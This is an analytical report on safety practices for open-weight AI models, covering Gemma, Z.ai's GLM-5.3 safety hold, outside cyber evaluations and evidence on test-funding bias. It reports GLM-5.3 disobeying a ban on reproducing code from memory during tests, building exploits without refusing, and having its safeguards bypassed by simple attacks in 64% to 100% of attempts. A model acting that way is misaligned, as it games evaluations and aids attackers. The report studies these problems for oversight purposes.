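When Google DeepMind released Gemma 3, it wrote of "upholding the commitments" made in its Frontier Safety Framework, and it used the same words for Gemma 4. The framework, Google's equivalent of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without precautions.

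The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) probably does not require anything for most Gemma models. It defines a frontier model as one whose general abilities "near or exceed those of other Google models", and Google must assess such a model against the framework's critical capability levels before its first general release. For other models, Google "may" run a preliminary check of things like size and benchmark scores to decide whether a full assessment is needed. Google could therefore release a Gemma model well behind Gemini without testing it for dangerous abilities and still meet every commitment in the framework.

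The definition compares Google's models with one another and not with a fixed level of danger. As Gemini improves, Gemma can improve as well and remain outside the framework. Gemma 4's GPQA score is almost 20 points above the one Google reported for Gemini 2.0 Pro a year earlier, yet it could still count as a model behind the frontier. (This version of the framework appeared on 17 April 2026, two weeks after Gemma 4, so it did not govern that release.)

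Google also allows open weights for models that do reach a critical level. Such models normally need strong security, because anyone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards. Google can accept weaker security if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. It must still find that its safeguards have reduced the risk of misuse to an acceptable level, but it can take into account rival models that are equally capable and less protected. OpenAI and Meta used the same marginal-risk reasoning.

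Google names no outside body that tested any Gemma model before release. For Gemma 4, it credits "internal safety and responsible AI teams". Outsiders wrote the chemistry questions for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, and paid volunteers took part in the persuasion studies, but neither group reviewed Google's conclusions. Google's Frontier Safety Framework calls for involving outside parties only "where required or appropriate". A newsletter review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the latest version an improvement but objects that it still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. This criticism is stronger for Gemma because Google's staff also decide whether the framework's tests are needed.

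### OpenAI's criticism and Google's silence

Wallace and colleagues criticised developers for studying only the released version of a model, citing the first Gemma report and Meta's Llama 3 paper. They wrote that these developers estimated harm by reporting how often a model refuses unsafe prompts.

The description is a little unfair to both companies. Meta had also run trials with human participants, and Google had tested Gemma 2 for hacking and self-proliferation by the time OpenAI published its criticism. But the main point is right about every generation of Gemma, because Google has never reported results for a copy that it fine-tuned for harm, or even for one with its refusals removed.

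The criticism is too mild in one respect. Mesnard and colleagues explain that Google also published the base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Google filtered some harmful material out of the base models' training data, but its safety scores come from the instruction-tuned versions. Somebody who wants a Gemma model without refusals can start from a base model, which has no refusal training to remove.

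Google has not responded to OpenAI in its Gemma reports. The closest it comes is Google DeepMind's statement that it tested Gemma 4 "without safety filters" to measure the model's inherent abilities and behaviour. Testing without filters is more realistic, but it leaves in place the refusals trained into the model. Google understood this problem from the start. Mesnard and colleagues conceded in 2024 that Google could not stop bad actors from fine-tuning Gemma for malicious purposes.

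### Senator Blackburn's complaint

The best-known harm from Gemma so far is a set of false statements about a US senator, which involved no attacker and no retraining. On 30 October 2025, Blackburn (2025), a Republican from Tennessee, wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about what the model had said about her. When asked whether she had been accused of rape, Gemma invented an allegation of non-consensual acts during a 1987 campaign for the state senate and supplied links to news stories. Nobody had made such an accusation, the campaign was in 1998, and the links led to error pages or unrelated articles. At a Senate hearing the day before, she had raised Gemma's false claims about the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. Starbuck had already brought a related defamation suit, according to Outlook Business' *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio*.

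Blackburn asked which internal tests and filters Google used to prevent such statements and why they had failed. Axios' *Google responds to Sen. Blackburn in AI "hallucination" clash* (2025) quotes from the reply by Karan Bhatia, Google's head of government affairs. Bhatia called the statements hallucinations, a technical problem common to all language models that affects people of every political view. He wrote that small open models like Gemma "are not designed to be factual assistants" and that problems arise when users enter a misleading premise. The last point is weak because the question Blackburn quoted asked whether something had happened, without assuming that it had, and the correct answer was no.

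Google already had evidence of the weakness. Mesnard and colleagues had listed hallucinations among the risks of open models in 2024. Blackburn did not specify which Gemma model she meant, but Gemma 3 was the main generation at the time. The largest Gemma 3 model got 10.0% right on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, compared with 44.3% for Gemini 2.0 Pro. Google published Gemma's score in a table of general benchmarks and did not include false claims about real people among the harms it tested for.

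The episode also exposes a gap in the argument from a stronger model, which assumes that risk rises with ability. That is reasonable for hacking or weapons, but less able models often invent more facts. Among the Gemma 3 models, the SimpleQA score falls from 10.0% for the largest to 2.2% for the smallest. A low score can mean that a model declined to answer, but a model that knows less has more occasions to invent an answer. Blackburn later pointed out that Gemini did not make up an allegation when asked the same question. She took this as proof that Google had chosen to release Gemma without safeguards it knew how to build. It could equally reflect Gemini's better knowledge, but in either case Gemini's result did not show that Gemma would answer safely.

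Google's list of content rules for Gemma 4 still does not mention false accusations against real people, and the model's main benchmark table no longer includes SimpleQA.

### What Google could withdraw

Whitwam (2025), in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint*, reports that Google announced the removal within hours of the letter's publication. AI Studio is a website for developers, controlled by Google, where people could type questions to Gemma. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, Google said non-developers had been using the site to ask Gemma factual questions, which it had never intended. Developers could still reach the model through Google's programming interface.

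The weights also stayed available. In a second letter, published in the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), Blackburn wrote that Google had acknowledged this and that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of other products. She wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma, though that figure probably counts downloads rather than people. She concluded correctly that Google had not contained the model. She demanded that Google shut its models down until it could control them, but Google could shut down only the copies on its own servers.

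Removing Gemma from AI Studio protected some people, since casual users are the most likely to believe a false answer. Google can also train a more accurate model, but it cannot make developers switch to it. It has since given up some legal control over how people use Gemma. The first Gemma's terms of use banned a list of harmful purposes, but Google released Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such list.

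## Z.ai's two-week safety hold on GLM-5.3 and the tests that followed

In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, but held back the weights for about two weeks of safety checks because it thought the model was good enough at hacking to justify the delay. Z.ai advertised the model's hacking scores, whereas Google had published fewer results on dangerous abilities as Gemma improved. But Z.ai disclosed little about the checks. After it released the weights, several outside bodies tested the model.

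### What outsiders had found in GLM-5.2

Z.ai released the previous model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers and finished testing 22 days later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) lists the centre's findings in each area beside any Z.ai had reported. Three of the four developer entries are empty because Z.ai had published no results for hacking, safeguards, or resistance to attacks that hijack an AI agent.

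The remaining area was general ability. Z.ai had placed the model's coding roughly between two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding. But GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's unpublished programming test, which developers could not have trained on. CAISI also reran two public tests, one in science and one in mathematics, and got the same scores as Z.ai. The scores CAISI checked were therefore accurate, but the broader claim Z.ai based on its results was too generous.

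CAISI rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as equal to that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. One of its tests, ExploitBench, covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model has to turn each flaw into an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack a computer, and it gets credit for each stage it reaches. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release.

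In CAISI's safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to build an exploit without stating a harmful purpose. CAISI tested only the unaltered model, with its trained refusals in place, so it describes these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how far open models trailed closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* came out on 17 July, the day CAISI published its assessment. AISI used two kinds of test:

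- **Short tasks.** Models had five attempts at each of 70 problems, ranging from ones a data analyst could solve to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier.
- **Long attacks.** Models tried to work through a simulated company network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model released nearly seven months earlier.

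AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so open models were catching up. It trusted the short tasks more because it had many more of them. It also thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, because it had made no special effort to raise their scores. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6.

AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would soon repeat the big jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 came out a month later.

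### The scores Z.ai announced

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It had made the model by training GLM-5.2 further, without building a new base model. *GLM-5.3*, the company's model card, gives these hacking results:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 (open) | Claude Fable 5 (closed) | GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws, 1,507 tasks | 84.5% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
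| ExploitGym: exploits built within a nominal six hours, 869 tasks | 130 | 39 | 70 | 247 | 293 |
| ExploitBench: progress towards a full exploit | 54.4% | 24.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |

News reports led with GLM-5.3's first place on CyberGym, but its lead over Fable 5 was about 11 tasks in a single run, which could easily be chance. The exploit tests matter more to an attacker. GLM-5.3 trailed the best closed models by a wide margin on these tests, but it more than doubled its predecessor's scores and beat Kimi K3, another Chinese model, by 22 points on ExploitBench. Z.ai would therefore have struggled to make the argument OpenAI made for gpt-oss, that its release added little to what people could already download.

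Z.ai adjusted each model's six hours on ExploitGym for the speed at which the model normally produces text, using 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. noze's *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by an Italian technology company, interprets this as giving each model the same number of tokens. Z.ai's description seems to imply instead that GLM-5.3 could write nearly three times as much as Kimi K3 in the same nominal time. If so, the test partly rewards speed, and the gap between the two models is smaller than it looks.

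ExploitBench allows a check on Z.ai's honesty, because CAISI had run it on three of the same models. Z.ai reports 24.4% for GLM-5.2, where CAISI got 21.4%; 40.0% for Opus 4.8, where CAISI got 38.1%; and 32.2% for Kimi K3, where CAISI got 32%. These are close matches given that the two used different set-ups.

Z.ai had little reason to understate the model's hacking ability, because it was selling that ability through OpenVuln, a service it launched alongside the model to scan code for flaws. People usually worry that a developer testing its own model won't try hard enough to find a dangerous skill. When customers want the skill, the developer tries hard and publishes the result. That makes Z.ai's hacking scores more believable than a low score would be. But the scores don't show how carefully Z.ai would test a skill that nobody wants to buy, such as helping a novice with a pathogen. The model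 card has no results for biological or chemical weapons.

Z.ai calls the model's hacking skill "emergent" in the card and says it developed faster than expected. This is only partly surprising, because the company had trained the model on hacking tasks. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai set out to make the model better at finding flaws, and the model's ability to exploit them grew beyond that aim.

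### What happened during the two weeks

Z.ai wrote in its announcement that the model created "clear dual-use risks", meaning that the same skill serves defenders and attackers. According to a Wired article republished by ChinaTechNews (*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026)), Z.ai promised that selected security partners would evaluate the model in controlled settings first. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the delay was for testing and strengthening the safety and security controls. Z.ai also acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after release.

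Accounts differ on who could use GLM-5.3 in the meantime. The Wired article describes a limited release to trusted partners. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, cites Z.ai's own pages as showing that the model was available from the start through its programming interface and paid coding products. Both accounts could be true if, as KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* suggests, Z.ai limited only the most sensitive hacking functions to partners and verified users. In that case, ordinary customers could already pay to use the model, and the hold applied to the weights and certain functions. Offering hosted access before releasing the weights was sensible, because Z.ai could still filter and monitor use on its own servers.

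None of these accounts names the partners who evaluated the model during the hold. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), which uses Z.ai's former name, lists Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security firms, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, as having worked with Z.ai on trials. Some of them may also have taken part in the hold. But the reported trials, which used the model to find 2,436 flaws in 269 real software projects, measured its usefulness rather than its safeguards. Testing the safeguards would mean measuring how often the model helps an attacker and whether it still refuses after somebody has retrained it.

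The model card describes the hacking benchmarks in enough detail for others to repeat them, but it has no results from the hold. It does not give a refusal rate, a level of ability that would have stopped the release, or a score for a copy that Z.ai had trained for harm, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. It also describes no changes to the model during the two weeks. Its CyberGym and ExploitBench scores are the ones Z.ai announced on 14 August. Z.ai may have added refusals without affecting those scores, or it may have published the same model it had at the start of the hold.

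The company also announced the release date before the evaluation finished. It could still have postponed the release if the partners had found something serious. But a developer that sets a date without stating what results would change it has promised only a delay, and outsiders cannot tell whether the evaluation influenced its decision.

Z.ai announced the weights on 28 August. According to noze, the files were already online on 25 August, so the hold may have lasted only 11 days. Anyone could download them without applying for access. Hugging Face, which hosts them, has since counted more than 440,000 downloads in its record for *GLM-5.3*, though one user can account for many downloads.

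One visible change was the licence. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The new licence is nearly the same, but noze points out that it adds a condition for companies that sell access to the model and, with their affiliates, have revenue above $10 billion a year. They must first pass a security review whose scope and method Z.ai decides. The condition has some safety value because large hosting companies are among the few that can monitor what customers do with an open model. It also gives Z.ai a say over its biggest potential competitors in selling access, and it does not stop a criminal from misusing a private copy.

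The two-week hold also gave defenders a head start, which may have been its most useful effect. Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Anthropic had used the same idea on a larger scale with Mythos Preview, giving trusted defenders access for months while keeping the weights private. Maintainers of hundreds of projects could not have fixed everything in two weeks, but Z.ai would have lost customers if it had waited longer. Its valuation also put it under pressure to keep releasing models. The company had listed its shares in Hong Kong in January, and CAISI reports that by mid-July its market value had risen about tenfold to $65 billion, on annual revenue of $105 million.

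### The smaller model that Z.ai did not hold back

Z.ai also released GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 321 billion parameters to the larger model's 753 billion. Z.ai had already offered Flash anonymously as Ox Alpha on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. DeepLearning.AI reports that Z.ai then identified the model and published its weights under the MIT licence while the larger model's weights were still on hold. DeepLearning.AI mentions no safety hold for Flash.

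Flash may be much weaker at hacking, in which case holding it back would have served little purpose. But Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.3 do not include Flash, so the card does not show how large the difference is. The smaller model also spread faster at first. By noze's count, it had 441,348 downloads on 2 September, against 94,403 for GLM-5.3. If Flash has a good part of the larger model's skill, Z.ai put its precautions on the version that fewer people could run.

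### What the later tests found

CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability on 17 September, three weeks after the weights came out. On 29 September, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which quotes CAISI's conclusion that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

Fasano and colleagues compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic describes as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 exploit attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so an open model matched it on this test in less than five months. That gap is within AISI's range of four to seven months, although AISI had been unwilling to assume the gap would stay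 so narrow after April's jump.

The team also tested whether simple techniques could get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in simulated attacks. The techniques worked between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the test, and none worked against Claude models with their safeguards switched on.

Irregular, a security research firm, reported its own tests in late October. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular gave the released model 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. Each required a chain of steps through a simulated network, such as breaking into one application and using it to reach internal machines. GLM-5.3 refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne,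 2026) adds that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. By that measure, GLM-5.3 was about eight months behind. Anthropic's comparison probably gave a different result because open models come closer to closed ones on single tasks than on long attacks, where a model has to keep to a plan and recover from mistakes. AISI had found the same pattern in GLM-5.2.

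Irregular also found a weakness in tests like these. It planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined, remembering the original code had helped the model by letting it compare the two versions. When Irregular forbade it to reproduce code from memory, the model repeatedly did so anyway. Closed models also rely on memory in this way. The finding suggests that scores on public code overstate how well a model would do on private software it has never seen, and that could apply to Z.ai's CyberGym result.

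A fourth body, Japan's AI Safety Institute, published its evaluation on 30 October. It found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai had reported a gain of the same size.

### How far to trust a rival's test

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, often at a much higher price. In one independent set of tests that DeepLearning.AI cites, GLM-5.3 scored 60 at $0.68 per task and Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34. Anthropic gains if businesses or governments conclude that the cheaper model is dangerous. It also chose the tests, ran them on both its own models and its rival's, and decided what to publish. Developers have the same freedoms when they assess their own models, which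 makes those assessments hard to trust.

The finding about ability is nevertheless well supported. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, and CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2%. The set-ups differed, but neither organisation had a reason to help Anthropic, and their scores were almost as close together as Anthropic's. The finding is also slightly awkward for Anthropic, since it means that a competitor had caught up with a model Anthropic had presented as exceptional.

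CAISI's support is narrow. Its conclusion, as Anthropic quotes it, ranks GLM-5.3 among open-weight models and does not equate it with Mythos Preview. CAISI is also part of a government that regards Chinese AI as a competitor, though in its July assessment it credited GLM-5.2 for strengths such as resisting hijacking attempts.

The exact range of 64% to 100% for safeguards rests on Anthropic's work alone, but two other evaluators support the general finding. CAISI had seen GLM-5.2 build exploits without refusing, and Irregular saw no refusals from GLM-5.3. Z.ai therefore had a public warning about this failure to refuse a month before it announced GLM-5.3, and whatever it did during the hold did not fix the problem.

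Z.ai may have left the gap open on purpose. Defenders also build exploits, to prove that a flaw is real. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because American models refused to help. A model that refused all such work would have been useless for the purpose Z.ai was advertising.

Anthropic's comparison with Claude fairly describes what each company offers, but it is weaker evidence about open weights than the percentages suggest, because Claude's protection includes filters on Anthropic's servers, which no downloadable model can have. Fasano and colleagues blame GLM-5.3's "lax safeguards" for increasing what malicious actors can do. But since others can train refusals away, most of the added risk comes from publishing the weights of a model this capable, and stricter refusals would have only temporarily slowed unskilled users.

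### Whether the lack of known attacks is reassuring

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, responded to the warnings by arguing in *The cyber risk discourse is broken* (October 2026) that little serious harm had appeared. He does not deny that the models are capable. In August he had called GLM-5.3's scores somewhat astounding and the model another step towards the "inevitable proliferation" of strong hacking abilities.

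Lambert had made a related argument about Mythos Preview. According to a summary in 4o4-ai's *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he objected that critics assume anyone who downloads a model can use it to full effect, when they would also need computing power and good tools. This is a reasonable point about a model with 753 billion parameters, but it weakens over time, because others had published compressed copies of GLM-5.3 within days, and hosting companies rent open models to customers who own no hardware.

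The lack of known attacks is not strong evidence, because serious attacks are unlikely to come to light quickly and investigators are unlikely to be able to tell which model the attacker used. Developers of open weights cannot trace misuse back to their models. Victims may not notice a break-in for months, and many never report it. Lambert was also writing within about two months of the release.

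The formula for test results given earlier in this report shows that silence is weak evidence in that situation. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 50% chance that somebody had used GLM-5.3 for a serious attack by October. Hearing nothing lowers that chance only to about 44% if the public would have heard about such an attack 20% of the time, but to about 17% if the public would have heard 80% of the time. Lambert's argument depends on the public hearing about such attacks something like 80% of the time.

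The lack of reported attacks is not evidence of hidden ones either, even if someone can explain why none has surfaced. Real attacks may be rare because criminals already have cheaper methods that work, or because defenders used the same models to fix the flaws first. Even a confirmed attack would prove less than it seems to, because attackers were already managing with other tools. Axios reports that in August, before anyone could download GLM-5.3, researchers found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

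The public evidence also overrepresents the benefits. Z.ai can publish a count of the flaws its models have found, and Hugging Face can describe how GLM-5.2 helped it, but an attacker who finds a flaw keeps quiet. Controlled tests are therefore a better guide to the risk than the news, though they have limits too. AISI's simulated networks, for instance, have no defenders watching for intruders, so the tests measure what GLM-5.3 can do against a passive target rather than how often attackers succeed against a real one.

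### Z.ai's answer and the framework it helped to write

Z.ai has publicly defended the release by arguing that defenders need open tools as much as attackers do. When it announced the model, the company wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield." Its fullest later statement is the framework for open-weight models that it published with Concordia AI in November 2026. Five of the framework's eight contributors work for Concordia AI and three for Z.ai.

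The framework has more requirements than Z.ai has reported meeting for GLM-5.3. Besides a test after hostile fine-tuning, Tse and colleagues want auditors to have full access to the weights. They want developers to publish documentation that lets outsiders examine the model and to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training, which would include the extra training that turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3. They would require the most intensive tests and an outside audit for a model that surpasses the best closed ones, but only light checks for one far behind them.

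To decide on release, developers weigh four things together: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. The result puts the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even for copies that somebody has altered for harm | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with protective measures | Restrict access or release in stages |
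| Red | The model crosses a line such as a specified level of danger in hacking or biology | Suspend the release |

The green zone sets a demanding standard because it covers the worst version of a model that anyone could make. But the framework attaches no scores to the zones, refers to a companion document for the red lines, and recommends a holistic judgement, as OpenAI did for its High threshold. Two developers could therefore put the same model in different zones and both claim to have followed the framework.

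Tse and colleagues do not say which zone GLM-5.3 belonged in, but they present its release as an example of good practice in staged access. In their account, vetted partners evaluated the model first, wider access through the programming interface came next, and Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Their only source is a post that Z.ai made on X on 14 August, the day of the announcement. That post could describe Z.ai's plans, but it could not show that Z.ai later completed the evaluations or what the results were. SemiAnalysis also reports that access through the interface was available from the start, which conflicts with the order of events that Tse and colleagues give.

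The example fits the framework poorly. Staged release is for the yellow zone, where the risk is tolerable only while protections last. Z.ai's restrictions ended within two weeks, after which anyone could download the model. The framework would justify unrestricted release if GLM-5.3 was in the green zone, but showing this would require evidence about maliciously altered copies. Tse and colleagues cite no such evidence for GLM-5.3, and they do not mention the tests by CAISI, Anthropic or Irregular when they discuss the model, although all three had appeared by then.

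Developers have good reasons to help write such standards, because they know which tests are practical and because rivals may accept rules more readily from a company that publishes weights than from one that campaigns against publishing them. Z.ai has also endorsed requirements that it did not show it had met, so critics can hold it to them. But a company can define good practice to include what it has already done. Concordia AI, which describes itself as independent, could have guarded against this by asking for the results of the hold before using it as a model for others.

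## How results change when the tested firm pays for the test

Researchers have hardly measured how a tester's stake in the result affects tests of dangerous AI abilities, but they have measured it in other industries. The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment on pollution audits in India and a large review of studies of drugs and medical devices.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which each factory chose and paid. The auditor was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator, which could close a factory that broke the limits. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. No firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator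 could ban firms that filed false reports.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly assigned the new system to 233 of the 473 factories in two industrial regions that qualified for audits by private firms.

| | Usual system | Changed system |
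|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central pool of money raised for the study |
| Average fee per audit | About $480 | About $900, fixed in advance |
| Re-checks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of readings again, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, about $700 to $1,050, depending on how well readings matched the re-checks |

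The usual fee didn't cover the cost of a proper audit, which was about $800 for a textile factory, the most common kind in the study. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements.

To see how accurate the usual audits were, the researchers also had the colleges re-check some factories still audited under the old rules. Auditors reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% of the re-checks were over it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. The auditors had evidently invented many of their numbers, choosing ones that would pass without attracting attention.

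Across all pollutants, auditors in the usual system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The changed system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Under the usual system, auditors reported about 84% of readings as within the limit, but re-checks found only 56%, so at most two thirds of the auditors' passing readings were correct. Under the changed system, auditors reported about 67% and re-checks found about 62%, so up to 92% of the passing readings were correct.

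Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from more honest firms joining the new system.

Factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories. Part of this difference comes from a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Only the worst polluters seem to have cleaned up, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Accurate reports probably affected only the worst polluters because the regulator was much more likely to penalize extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than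 10% of cases just above the limit.

### What the experiment cannot separate

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package because they had too few factories to test each part separately. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from ending direct payment. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on auditing AI, cites the experiment as evidence that audits were more accurate when a pool of government money paid for them. That overstates what the experiment showed about payment, and the pool held research funds, not government money.

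The evidence about the other parts of the new system is weaker. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, with no similar jump in the comparison group. But every auditor in the new system became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so another change that year could have contributed. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors who had recently been re-checked became more accurate at factories under the old rules, perhaps because they expected re-checks there too.

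Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. If a central pool pays the auditor but the factory still chooses which auditor to use, the factory can look for a lenient one. If nobody re-checks the readings, an auditor can keep the higher fee and take a bribe as well.

Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared the credit ratings that two agencies gave the same companies. One agency charged the companies it rated and the other charged investors. Their ratings differed more when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake. This suggests that fees can influence judgement even without the other problems in Gujarat, though the comparison was not an experiment.

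### Company-funded studies of drugs and devices

Medical companies often run or fund studies of their own products. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence, released *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* in 2017. In it, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues reviewed 75 papers that compared studies run or funded by these companies with studies funded by others. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

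| Finding | Risk ratio, company-funded against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product worked well | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| The overall conclusions favoured the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| The results on harms favoured the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| The conclusions agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 out of 100 independently funded studies had favourable results, about 64 out of 100 company-funded ones would. The results on harms are the closest comparison to testing whether an AI model is dangerous. However, they come from only four papers, and the range is too wide to tell whether funding made a difference.

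Standard quality checks did not explain the gap. They cover things such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, how many patients dropped out, and whether some outcomes went unreported. Company-funded studies did as well as the others on these points, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. The bias probably enters through choices the checks do not cover. The reviewers pointed to how sponsors frame the question, design the study, analyse the data and present the conclusions (Medical Xpress, 2017). For instance, a company could compare its drug with a weak alternative in a trial that passes every check.

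The evidence is limited because nobody assigned sponsors to studies at random. Companies may pay for trials of drugs that already look promising, so part of the gap may reflect better drugs. Cochrane rates the evidence on favourable results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Its reviewers still conclude that company sponsorship "leads to" more favourable findings, a causal claim that this kind of comparison can't prove.

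*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found a similar pattern in 409 more recent, influential trials with company sponsors. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by companies and 80% of those with mixed funding. Making the full study plan available did not clearly reduce the share of favourable results, which was 90% for trials with an available plan and 84% for the 50 without one. A company that preregisters a trial can still choose a favourable test when designing it.

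### Whether AI tests would show the same bias

Assessments of open-weight models resemble the drug studies more than the Gujarat audits. Nobody has shown that an AI developer invented a score for a dangerous ability, as Gujarat's auditors invented readings. But developers do choose which rival models to include and which experts a model has to beat, and similar choices can bias a drug trial. An outside reviewer who confirms that the developer ran each test properly could miss that kind of bias, as the standard checks did in medicine.

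Re-checking a test result is harder for AI. Pollution has a true value at a given place and time, and the colleges in Gujarat measured it with the same methods as the auditors. Drug trials usually have outcomes defined in advance, such as survival after a year. A score for a dangerous ability also depends on how well the testers draw that ability out of the model, so a less skilled second team may get a low score and seem to confirm a developer's underestimate. Copying Gujarat's accuracy bonus could then reward evaluators for agreeing on a number that is too low. Paying them for finding abilities that the developer had missed would be better, provided that others could reproduce the result.

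A developer can also bias a result without reporting a single false score. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites research showing that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. It gives a formula for how much someone gains by trying *N* versions and reporting the best:

expected best score ≈ μ + σ√(2 ln *N*)

Here μ is the average score and σ is the standard deviation, and the formula assumes that the scores differ only by chance. It gives a gain of about 2.6σ for 27 versions, but it overestimates when there are few versions, and the exact figure is about 2σ. The bias is reversed when a developer wants a low score. If a team runs a weapons test with three equally defensible set-ups and reports only the lowest result, that result will be about 0.85σ too low on average. Publishing all three would remove the bias.

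The data on AI scores mostly concern ordinary benchmarks, where developers want to do well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that outside evaluators often get substantially lower scores than developers report. It also reports that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had advance access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems were not told, and OpenAI disclosed the arrangement only on the day it announced o3's performance. This does not prove that OpenAI misused the answers.

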